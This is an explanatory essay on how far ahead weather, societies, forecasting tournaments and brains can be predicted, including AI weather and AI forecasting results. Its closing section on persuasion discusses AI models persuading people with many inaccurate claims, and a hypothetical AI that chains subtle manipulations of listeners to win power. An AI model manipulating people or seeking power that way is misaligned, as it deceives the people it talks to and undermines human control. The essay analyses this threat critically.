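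Chen and colleagues report that AI models have beaten leading physics-based models on common scores for forecasts up to ten days ahead. Beucler and colleagues find them competitive for forecasts from a few hours to about a month ahead. Forecasting centres are bringing them into daily use, and ECMWF has its own model, AIFS. The common scores often treat reanalysis as the truth, which may favour models trained on reanalysis. Physics-based models can still do better for record-breaking extremes, which by definition the AI models' training data don't contain.

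So far, AI has mainly made forecasts faster to compute, with little gain in range. Historically, each tenfold increase in computing power came with half to two thirds of a day of extra range. At that rate, cutting the computation needed by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 would correspond to two to three extra days. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues find that Pangu-Weather's forecasts of the 500 hPa height stay above the usual 60% threshold for 9.3 days, close to what physics-based models achieve.

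AI weather models take little computing power to run, but their forecasts also depend on computing done elsewhere. Beucler and colleagues point out that the leading AI models rely on physics-based models for their training data and usually for their starting states. If the physics-based models got worse, the AI forecasts would too. Forecasters can use the saved computing power for larger ensembles or better estimates of the starting state, but neither extends a ten-day forecast to thirty days by itself.

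### Starting states chosen with hindsight

The claim of a thirty-day forecast comes from Vonich and Hakim, who asked how good a GraphCast forecast could be if it started from the best possible state. They took a date in 2020, started GraphCast from ERA5 and compared the forecast with what actually happened. Because a neural network is a chain of simple operations, a computer can work backwards through it and calculate how each number in the starting state affected the final error. They then changed the starting state a little to reduce that error:

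$$x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}.$$

Here $L$ is the average squared error over the whole forecast and $\eta$ sets the size of the change. They repeated this up to a hundred times for a two-day forecast, then lengthened the forecast three days at a time, repeating the process at each length, until it covered two weeks.

They did this for 732 starting times, two a day throughout 2020. The squared error at ten days fell by 86% on average, so the typical error fell by about 63%, and the squared error fell by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the dates they extended the procedure to 32 days, which took about four hours per date on one graphics processor. These forecasts were as accurate at day 15 as ordinary GraphCast forecasts at day 5. Their correlation with the true 500 hPa height stayed above 60% for 27.5 days and remained statistically distinguishable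 from that of ordinary forecasts for 33 days.

None of these runs was a forecast in the ordinary sense. Finding the best starting state for 1 March requires weather data from the rest of March, which a forecaster on 1 March doesn't have. Vonich and Hakim also fitted the starting states to 32 days of weather, so the 33 days extend only one day past the data they used.

The researchers still see the result as evidence about the atmosphere. They argue that if small-scale errors erased all large-scale information within about two weeks, no starting state would lead to the right weather on day 30. But some starting states do, so the atmosphere is probably at least that predictable at large scales.

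A toy example shows the weakness in this argument. A rule starts with a number between 0 and 1, then repeatedly doubles it and drops the whole-number part. Before each doubling, it records heads if the number is at least one half and tails otherwise, so the record lists the binary digits of the starting number. After tossing a coin 30 times, someone can choose a starting number whose first 30 digits match the tosses. The rule then reproduces all 30, even though they were random, but predicts the thirty-first no better than a guess. Because a chaotic model is so sensitive to its starting conditions, anyone who knows the outcome can adjust those conditions to bring the model closer to it.

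As in the coin example, the longer runs needed very precise starting values. Errors in GraphCast double about once a day, so a difference that matters on day 32 can start out billions of times smaller. Vonich and Hakim used single precision for runs of up to 14 days and double precision for longer ones.

Weather is harder to match than a series of coin tosses. Over 32 days, two input states had to reproduce 128 output states, so the procedure had to match 64 numbers for each one it could adjust. But neighbouring points on a weather map are closely related, so far fewer of those numbers are independent. The runs fitted to 14 days of weather stayed more accurate than ordinary forecasts until about day 30, but this is weaker evidence than it appears, because any run close to the true weather on day 14 will stay close for a while afterwards, however it got there.

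Some of the correction probably fixes real errors in ERA5. On average, it strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and other studies suggest that ERA5 makes this circulation too weak. The average correction is the only part a forecaster could apply to a new date, but adding it to every starting state reduced the error by just 1% to 2% over 30 days.

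### Checking the corrections with a second model

If an optimized state is closer to the true state of the atmosphere, it should improve forecasts from other models too. Vonich and Hakim tested this by running Pangu-Weather from their 732 optimized starting states. The improvement peaked at four days, with 21% less error, compared with 62% in GraphCast. The two models had improved by similar amounts in their earlier study of a single heatwave, so the larger sample considerably weakened the case that the optimized states are closer to the truth. The test put the corrections at a slight disadvantage, since Pangu-Weather accepts only one of GraphCast's two input states, leaves out some of the variables and uses a finer grid. Even so, much of the improvement in GraphCast seems to have come from offsetting that model's own errors.

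*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), a follow-up study, supports this. Vonich and Hakim left the starting state unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each of 36 dates in 2017. Adjusting 1,536 numbers, equivalent to 0.004% of the model's parameters, cut the error on day ten by 71%. Adjusting about 90,000 cut it by 86%, about as much as changing the starting state did. So when the outcome is known, even a very small adjustment can make a ten-day forecast match it much more closely, and the improvement doesn't show whether the starting state or the model caused the original error.

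They then adjusted the starting state and GraphCast's parameters at once. The procedure kept a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. If the change helped GraphCast alone, the procedure adjusted GraphCast's parameters instead. In the first stage, which fitted five days of weather, only 17% of the proposed changes to the starting state met this test. In the second, which fitted ten days, 10% did.

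| Starting states | Error reduction in GraphCast | Error reduction in Pangu-Weather |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the gate | 79% | 14% |
| With the gate | 31% | 21% |

These figures are for the 500 hPa height, averaged over ten days. The gate narrowed the gap between the models from 64 to 10 percentage points, and Pangu-Weather's own forecasts improved. GraphCast recovered most of its lost accuracy, reaching 75%, when Vonich and Hakim also applied the adjustment to its parameters. Without the matching starting state, however, the parameter adjustment made GraphCast's forecasts 9% worse on day five.

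The 21% is a better guide than the 79% to how much the starting states improved. If errors double about every day and a half, as earlier estimates imply for forecasts of this length, a 21% reduction adds about half a day of range. Even this figure relies on hindsight, because the gate compared Pangu-Weather's forecasts with the known outcome. Both models were also trained on ERA5 and may share its errors. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that their thirty-day result points to a longer intrinsic limit, and they call for checks against independent observations and more models.

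### The missing butterfly effect

AI models also produce misleading estimates when researchers use them in twin experiments to measure the intrinsic limit directly, because they fail to reproduce the butterfly effect in the strict sense, in which smaller errors grow faster.

Selz and Craig (2023) ran ensembles with Pangu-Weather and ICON from 26 June 2021, a day with strong thunderstorms over North America. In one set, the starting states differed by about as much as the uncertainty in today's estimates of the atmosphere's state. The energy of the differences in high-altitude wind grew by a factor of about 1.7 a day in ICON. In Pangu-Weather it dipped at first, then grew by a factor of about 2.2 a day. After three days, the patterns of uncertainty in the two models were broadly similar.

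In the other set, the starting differences were a thousand times smaller. In ICON, they grew so fast for the first three hours that a full day at that rate would have multiplied their energy by about $10^{20}$. In Pangu-Weather, the energy of the differences grew only about threefold over the three days, leaving it five orders of magnitude below ICON's. Pangu-Weather behaves like a simple chaotic system, which, taken at face value, would suggest that there is no intrinsic limit to how far ahead weather can be predicted.

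A model can fail to reproduce the butterfly effect and still forecast well. According to earlier work by Selz and colleagues, the effect dominates error growth only when the starting error falls to about 10% to 20% of its present level. Above that level, large errors grow mostly on their own, and Pangu-Weather simulates that growth realistically. Its good scores today are therefore weak evidence of how far ahead forecasts could reach with much better measurements.

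In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) tested six newer models, including GraphCast and GenCast. None of these reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way either. Some showed rapid early error growth, but it came from numerical noise and in some cases disappeared when the same model ran on a different kind of processor. The four models whose sizes Selz and Craig list ranged from 31 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They suspect the training data is the cause, because model size and design made little difference.

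Chen and colleagues compared four models built to produce ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over five days. At wavelengths of 4,000 km and more, the spread of the AI ensembles grew realistically. At about 400 km, one model, NeuralGCM, started with less than a tenth of the spread in ECMWF's ensemble and did not catch up. The other three started with about as much spread as ECMWF's, which was already at its maximum, so the comparison at that scale was a poor test of how they treat tiny errors. All three studies used the same starting date, so they are less independent than they look.

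### Coarse data and backward forecasts

Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested the training data directly, with starting dates in every month of 2020 and 2021. They think the cause is coarse-graining, which means leaving out small scales, fast changes or some variables. The ERA5 training data come from a model with a grid of about 31 km, and most AI models use only one snapshot every 6 or 24 hours, so a thundercloud can form and vanish between snapshots.

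Pangu-Weather consists of four separate networks, trained with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Its designers meant the short-step networks only to fill the gaps between daily forecasts, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each network continuously. As the step shrank from 24 hours to 1 hour, the useful range fell from 9.3 days to 2.0, and small errors began to grow rapidly, somewhat as they do in ICON. The one-hour network takes 24 times as many steps as the 24-hour network, so in this case more computing shortened the useful range.

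A simpler explanation for part of that fall is that a network makes a new error at every step, and 24 times as many steps let more errors build up. The one-hour network also became unstable near the poles and produced too much fine detail. Hassanzadeh and colleagues therefore call its error growth "butterfly-like" and don't claim that it is the real butterfly effect.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues found clearer evidence in a simpler system, the Lorenz 96 model, which has 8 slow variables representing large-scale weather and 256 fast ones representing small-scale processes. They trained networks of identical design, one on only the slow variables at every tenth time step and another on all the variables at every step. The first forecast the slow variables with about a seventh of the second's error but showed no butterfly effect, while the second showed rapid, butterfly-like error growth. The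 Lyapunov exponent of the slow variables was about eight times smaller in the first network than in the true system.

A network trained on data without the fast variables learns only the slow rate at which large errors grow. That rate is roughly right for the errors in today's forecasts but far too slow for tiny ones.

Coarse data also allow AI models to infer past weather from present conditions, which should be almost impossible. Hassanzadeh and colleagues reversed the training pairs so that the network learned to calculate yesterday's weather from today's, a method they call backcasting. A backcasting model trained on ERA5 stayed skilful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for the equivalent forecasting model.

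Physics-based equations can't backcast, or reconstruct past weather from the present state. Friction and mixing erase differences, so many different pasts lead to nearly the same present. When the equations run backwards, tiny errors grow very quickly, fastest at the smallest scales, and the calculation soon breaks down. The networks avoid this because they have learned a smoother system that loses less information. In the Lorenz 96 experiments, backcasting also broke down once the training data included all the variables at every step.

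### Two readings and how to test them

Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the missing butterfly effect may be an advantage. A physics-based model uses approximate formulas for the average effect of small scales on large ones, whereas an AI model learns this effect from data. The AI model can therefore account for the small scales without the rapid error growth caused by simulating them. If they are right, theories of predictability need to be re-examined. Vonich and Hakim went further in their first study and suggested that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large scales.

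Selz and Craig think the AI models fail to capture a real limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted. Their evidence for this limit comes from theory and from physics-based simulations, which have flaws of their own.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. A model that represents the average effect of thunderstorms can make excellent forecasts for as long as that average is a good guide. But individual thunderstorms depart from the average, and those departures still push the large-scale weather away from the forecast, even if the model leaves out this error growth. Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain well why AI forecasts are accurate, but their explanation gives little reason to expect the forecasts to stay accurate beyond the limit that physics-based simulations indicate. An ensemble from a model that leaves out this error growth would also become overconfident if starting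 errors ever became very small.

Researchers could test the claim by applying the hindsight method to simulated weather. They would run a detailed physics-based model twice from almost the same starting state until the two runs differed as much as unrelated weather, then search for GraphCast starting states that reproduce each run for 30 days. If the search succeeds for both, a 30-day match is possible even when the large-scale starting state doesn't determine the outcome, and the 2020 result is no evidence of a longer limit. If it fails for the simulated weather after two or three weeks but succeeds for the real atmosphere, the physics-based model probably exaggerates the effect of small errors. Based on the computing time reported by Selz and Craig, two 30-day runs on a 2.5 km grid would take about five million core-hours. A 20 km grid would take far less, but it underestimates the growth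 of small errors.

Real forecasts would settle the question more directly, provided they started only from observations made before the forecast began and were scored against measurements not used in training. The estimates of the limit would be wrong if each halving of the starting error kept adding about the same number of days of skill, even past two or three weeks, but the limit would be real if the gains shrank towards nothing. The two views lead to different predictions only when starting errors are well below a fifth of today's, and no weather service can yet measure the atmosphere that accurately.

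## Forecasting people and societies: chaos, missing data and reactions to the forecast

Weather forecasters know the equations of the atmosphere well and can check their forecasts every day. People who forecast elections, markets or careers have no such equations and get fewer chances to check. Their forecasts often fail, but this doesn't show that societies are chaotic, because missing data, changing rules and people's reactions to the forecast can cause the same failures.

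### Whether societies are chaotic

History surely shows some sensitive dependence. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein suggest imagining the 20th century if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, a microscopic difference that would have changed the fate of whole countries. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) quotes them in a discussion of how far any intelligence could predict events.

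A system is chaotic in the technical sense only if it has a positive Lyapunov exponent, so a striking example isn't enough to show chaos. Researchers who know the system's equations can measure the exponent by comparing pairs of runs that start from slightly different states. Without equations, they have to search a long record for moments when the system was in nearly the same state and see how quickly the later events diverged.

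That takes an enormous amount of data. Suppose that $D$ variables describe a society, and that two states count as close when every variable agrees to within a tenth of its usual range. There are $10^D$ distinguishable states, so a record needs roughly $10^D$ entries before a typical state has a close neighbour in it. With five variables, that is 100,000 entries, or more than 8,000 years of monthly statistics. Random noise also drives similar states apart, as chaos does. A society with the same unemployment and inflation in two different years is also not really in the same state if its laws and technology have changed in between.

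Simple models of people can be chaotic. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, simulated two players who learned a version of rock-paper-scissors by favouring moves that had worked well. In some cases their strategies varied chaotically and never settled. Real societies are harder to classify. AI Impacts, in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), suggests that markets and some traffic flows probably involve chaos, but acknowledges that chaos is hard to prove in systems with many variables. Without a reliable Lyapunov exponent, forecasters can't use the horizon formula for simple chaotic systems to calculate how far ahead a society is predictable.

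They can still ask why particular forecasts fail, and the answer determines what would improve them:

| Cause of failure | Example | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive dependence | A few early listeners happen to pick one song over another | Finer measurements, or waiting to see how things start |
| Missing data | A survey never asked about the thing that mattered | More or better data |
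| Changing rules | A new technology makes past patterns a poor guide | Recent data, or a theory of the change |
| Reactions to the forecast | Investors trade on a predicted price rise until it disappears | Secrecy, or a forecast that allows for the reaction |

### Eight copies of a music market

Researchers can rerun a small market, even though they can't rerun history. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did so in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, using a website where 14,341 visitors could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly assigned the others to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with no downloads.

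The same songs had different success in each of the eight worlds. The researchers measured unpredictability as the difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds, averaged over all pairs of worlds. Outcomes were more unpredictable when people could see one another's choices, and even more so when the site listed the songs in order of popularity. Hits also became bigger. The best songs, judged by the choices of people who saw no download counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well. The rest could finish almost anywhere in the rankings. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", a song that ranked 26th in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another.

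Even a forecaster who knew everything about the songs could not have predicted which world would favour "Lockdown". This is not chaos of Lorenz's kind, because each new visitor adds new randomness and the differences between worlds eventually stop growing.

A simple model called Pólya's urn shows how that happens. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The share of red balls settles down, but it is equally likely to settle at any value between 0 and 1. Once the urn holds $n$ balls, a share $p$ of them red, the final share typically differs from $p$ by

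$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n+1}}.$$

If the split is even, this is 29 percentage points at the start, 5 points with 100 balls and 1.6 points with 1,000. The effect of each draw shrinks from large at the start to hardly any later on. A forecaster who watches the first hundred draws therefore learns far more than one who spends the same time analysing the urn beforehand. In a chaotic system, by contrast, an observation becomes less useful as time passes.

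### Online cascades and teenagers' lives

Outside the laboratory, there is usually only one world to observe, so it is harder to tell chance from missing data. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) set out the problem in *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems*. Let $S$ be how successful something turns out to be and $X$ everything the forecaster knows beforehand. The variation in success then splits into two parts:

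$$\text{Var}(S) = \text{Var}\big(E[S \mid X]\big) + E\big[\text{Var}(S \mid X)\big].$$

The first part is the variation that a perfect model could predict from $X$. The second is the variation that remains among cases with the same $X$. More computing power can help a model predict more of the first part, but only new information can shrink the second.

The researchers tried to predict how widely links posted on Twitter would spread. They had data on the users, the content and the users' past success, but their best models explained less than half of the variation in spread. They then simulated the spread of posts on an artificial network they knew everything about. Good predictions were possible only if the posts were all of similar quality and the forecaster knew that quality exactly. Even a small uncertainty about quality greatly reduced how accurate the predictions could be.

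Predictions about individual lives have fared worse. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest based on a study that had followed 4,242 American families from a child's birth. The 160 teams received 12,942 variables on each family, collected between the child's birth and age nine, and predicted six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's grades and whether the family had been evicted.

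The organisers scored predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen, using

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error of the predictions}}{\text{squared error of always guessing the average}}.$$

The best $R^2$ scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An $R^2$ of 0.2 means the typical error is only 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average, and 0.05 means it is less than 3% smaller. The winning machine-learning models did only slightly better than a simple regression with four variables.

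To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They found that some of the error came from things the survey had not recorded, either because nobody asked or because they happened after its last interview. The rest was learning error, which arises when an algorithm has too few examples to find the right pattern. The data had three times as many variables as families, so learning error was bound to be a problem.

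Larger datasets can reduce learning error. Savcisens and colleagues (2023), in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, trained a neural network on Danish national registers covering millions of people. It beat older methods at predicting which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. But even a complete register can't include events that haven't happened yet, such as an accident next year. The poor results of the Fragile Families Challenge are strong evidence that life outcomes are hard to predict from surveys, but they are only weak evidence that lives are chaotic.

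### Epidemics, and forecasts that people act on

An epidemic can be hard to forecast even when its equations are simple. In *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) fitted a standard epidemic model, extended to include lockdowns, to the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain. Data from before the peak were not enough to determine when it would come, or even whether the lockdown was strict enough to stop the spread. The same was true of artificial data that contained no errors. Forecasts were reliable for a short time, after which the epidemic's possible paths diverged very quickly.

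This error comes from a wrong growth rate in the model rather than from chaos. Suppose cases double every 3 days, but a forecaster estimates 3.3 days. After 30 days, cases have grown 1,024-fold, compared with 545-fold in the forecast. After 60 days, the forecast is too low by a factor of 3.5. A small error in the starting state does much less harm, since an epidemic that begins with 1% more cases runs only about an hour ahead of an otherwise identical one. A better estimate of the growth rate, or a new one every few days, helps more than a perfect count of today's cases.

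Unlike the weather, an epidemic may also change in response to a forecast. If people believe a forecast that cases are about to soar, they may stay at home, which lowers the growth rate and makes the forecast wrong.

Sometimes a forecaster can allow for people's reaction to the forecast. Let $p$ be the published forecast and $f(p)$ the outcome after people hear it. The forecast comes true if $p = f(p)$. Suppose that 80% of a town's drivers would take the motorway if they heard no forecast, and that each percentage point of predicted traffic deters half a percentage point of drivers, so that $f(p) = 80 - p/2$. If the forecast were 80%, only 40% would take the motorway, but a forecast of about 53% would come true. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that a correct public forecast exists as long as people's reactions change continuously with the forecast.

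Abrupt reactions to a forecast can make it impossible to publish a correct one. In 1994, the economist Brian Arthur imagined a bar that 100 people want to visit, but only if fewer than 60 come. If they all believe a forecast of fewer than 60, everyone goes, and if they all believe a forecast of 60 or more, nobody does. Even a superintelligence could not publish a correct number in this case, though it could keep a correct one private.

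Financial markets come close to this case because traders profit by acting on forecasts. McLean and Pontiff measured the effect in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), using 97 patterns that academic papers had found in share prices. The profit from following a pattern was 26% lower after the period the paper had studied but before publication, and 58% lower after publication. Part of the first drop probably occurred because some patterns were flukes. The further drop suggests that investors read the papers and weakened the patterns by trading on them.

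### Accuracy against lead time

Forecasting tournaments measure how well people predict events without equations. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known early study, in which 284 experts made political and economic forecasts over about two decades. According to Kahneman and Klein, the experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Tetlock and Gardner say in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the experts' accuracy declined towards chance for events about five years ahead.

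Tetlock and colleagues later found that some people forecast much better than others. These superforecasters had no special expertise in most of the questions, such as whether North Korea would launch a new missile by a given date. A 2015 study, cited in the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from events that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* gives 100 days instead of 60, possibly because it compares overall accuracy. Either way, ordinary forecasters were well short of any intrinsic limit, since people with access to the same public information could forecast equally well at least three times as far ahead.

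There is little evidence on longer-range forecasts. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* looked for past forecasts of ten years or more and found that many were too vague to score. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), did score forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. This may be because a nuclear programme takes many years to build, and forecasters can use its slow progress as they use slow changes in the ocean to forecast seasonal weather.

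### AI forecasters catch up

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, especially teams of humans with simple automated tools. They expected most of the remaining error to be irreducible. At the time, AI was clearly worse than trained humans at such forecasts.

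The gap has since almost closed. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots answer the same questions. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the average scores, and the last column of the table converts them into probabilities.

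| Season | Bots' score against the professionals | Probability bots gave to the actual outcome, compared with the professionals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

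The difference in summer 2026 was far from statistically significant. Adding more bots did not help. A team of all 274 scored −12.08.

A second comparison comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* put the best language model, GPT-4.5, at 0.101 and superforecasters at 0.081, and projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above them on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms,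 which no AI had done before.

On 5 September 2026 an AI for the first time won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open contest with hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times reports that the winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours on it and a couple of thousand dollars on data and computing. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, so the Cup is a weaker test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction than the matches against professionals.

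Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the ForecastBench result. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. The institute has to extrapolate from that round to today's questions, and acknowledges that this becomes less reliable with time. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that some models copy market prices. When GPT-4.5 could see those prices, its forecasts correlated with them at 0.994. A system that copies a crowd of people would match good human forecasters but could not surpass them.

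The company has a commercial interest, but both objections are reasonable. They apply less to Metaculus's own tournaments, which use fresh human forecasts. In spring 2026, Metaculus also hid those forecasts from the bots. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore held so far, but only narrowly, because AI now forecasts as well as trained humans, though nobody has yet shown that it does meaningfully better.

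### Better probabilities or a longer horizon

A better score can come from two kinds of improvement. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates cases with different chances. The Brier score combines them:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration error} - \text{resolution} + \bar{o}(1-\bar{o}),$$

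where $\bar{o}$ is the share of events that happen. If 30% of events happen, someone who always says 30% is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, and scores 0.21. That is the guess from long-run statistics, so a forecast passes its horizon when its resolution no longer exceeds its calibration error.

Better calibration can therefore extend a practical horizon, just as shrinking a weather forecast towards the long-term average keeps it useful for longer. But calibration can't help once resolution has fallen to zero.

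Some of AI's progress is calibration of exactly this kind. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, although it was less accurate than prices in busy prediction markets. One of its steps multiplies the log-odds of each forecast by a fixed number:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \sqrt{3}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This raises a 70% forecast to 81% and lowers a 10% forecast to about 2%, which corrects for excessive caution. It never changes which of two events has the higher forecast probability, so it adds no new information about the world.

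Computing power can reduce the problem of missing data by allowing wider research, as long as someone has already published the data. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, says an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government files. For another, it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans.

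Neither kind of progress shows that forecasts now reach further ahead. The Metaculus Cup covers four months. According to *ForecastBench* (2025), the benchmark's questions on data series cover horizons from 7 days to 10 years, but its human comparison dates only from mid-2024, so no three-year forecast from that round could have come due by July 2026. A new system can enter the main leaderboard 50 days after it submits its forecasts. The parity result therefore mostly concerns forecasts made weeks or months ahead.

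To test for a longer forecasting horizon, researchers would instead score one system on similar questions at several lead times and find where it stopped beating long-run frequencies. The questions would have to be similar because some long-range questions are easier than short-range ones. For example, forecasting that a stable border won't move in ten years is safer than forecasting next week's share price.

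To guide decisions, planners also need to know what would happen under each of several policies, which is harder to forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute is now trying a method that resembles Lorenz's paired runs, using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times. The same method could measure how quickly two histories of a simulated society diverge, although real societies don't have fixed rules as the game does.

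Changing rules have already made forecasts about AI less accurate. Astral Codex Ten notes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. Good forecasters usually start from how often similar things happened in the past, which works badly when change is accelerating.

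Nobody knows how much room for improvement remains. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) accepts that there is a limit to how predictable social systems are, but says we don't know where it is. If AI forecasters keep getting better at research and reasoning while their scores level off near those of the best humans, that would suggest the limit is close. A few months of near-equal scores are not enough evidence to tell.

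### Chaos in brains

AI Impacts argues that simulating a person's brain would not predict the person's behavior for long. Networks of neurons can behave chaotically, typically with a Lyapunov time of less than a second. Where the relevant activity is chaotic, even a copy of a brain as exact as physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second.

There is good physiological evidence that small errors grow rapidly in the brain. London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding in cortex*, recorded from neurons in rats and estimated that one extra spike (a brief electrical pulse that neurons use to signal) in a neuron causes about 28 additional spikes in the neurons it connects to. A simulation that misplaced a single spike would soon have the wrong pattern of spikes.

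But a forecast that gets the exact pattern of spikes wrong may still predict behaviour correctly. London and colleagues concluded that the cortex must mostly encode information in how often neurons fire, because the exact timing is too noisy to rely on. Similarly, the large eddies in a turbulent flow stay predictable long after forecasts of the smallest ones have failed. A neuron's Lyapunov time limits how far ahead we can forecast its firing, but we need a separate estimate for a person's decisions.

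Physics-based weather models beat long-run statistics for more than a week, even though the tiniest errors in Selz and Craig's detailed simulations at first grew by a factor of 2.7 roughly every hour. The time small errors take to grow by that factor is called the Lyapunov time. AI Impacts compares brains to the weather and suggests that a detailed model does worse than statistics beyond the Lyapunov time, but this is wrong for the weather.

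The page acknowledges that some brain activity isn't chaotic, that some chaotic activity has stable statistics, and that people predict one another fairly well by imagining themselves in the other's place. Its narrower claim, that some details of behaviour are inherently unpredictable, is much easier to defend than a general one-second limit.

Language models can already imitate particular people to some extent without any data on their brains. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each, then gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer survey questions as that person. The models matched 69% of the people's answers. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated only about 81% of their own answers, so the models were about 85% as accurate as the people were consistent. Survey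 answers are much easier to predict than actions in a new situation, but these predictions were about individuals and stayed fairly accurate for far longer than a second.

### Persuasion that works on averages

AI Impacts also infers that people are harder to manipulate than some fear. If a superintelligence can't emulate someone, it can't test thousands of messages on a copy of that person and pick the one that works. AI Impacts adds that precisely tailored text or images, like those that fool image-recognition systems, should be less effective if a person's exact response is unpredictable.

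A persuader doesn't need to predict any one person's exact response, however. Suppose one message convinces 50 people in 100 and another convinces 53. In a trial that shows each message to 5,000 people, the measured difference has a typical sampling error of one percentage point, so the trial will almost certainly identify the better message.

Experiments suggest that AI persuasion works largely like this. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made little difference. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. The most persuasive models packed their messages with factual claims, many of them inaccurate.

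Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interest. Giving to charity isn't clearly against the donor's interest, so the result doesn't refute them, but it does show that it's possible to be much more persuasive than expert humans.

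Unpredictability still protects people against one kind of manipulation. AI Impacts describes a story in which an AI says something that subtly changes a listener's tone of voice, which affects the next person the listener meets, and so on until the AI has won power. Knowing how people respond on average is little help with such a plan, because every step has to work on a particular person. If ten steps each had a 90% chance of working, the chain would succeed only 35% of the time, and a change in someone's tone of voice is unlikely to have nearly that reliable an effect. An AI doesn't need such a chain if it talks to millions of people or can see each reply before choosing its next sentence.

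## What it would take to measure the present well enough

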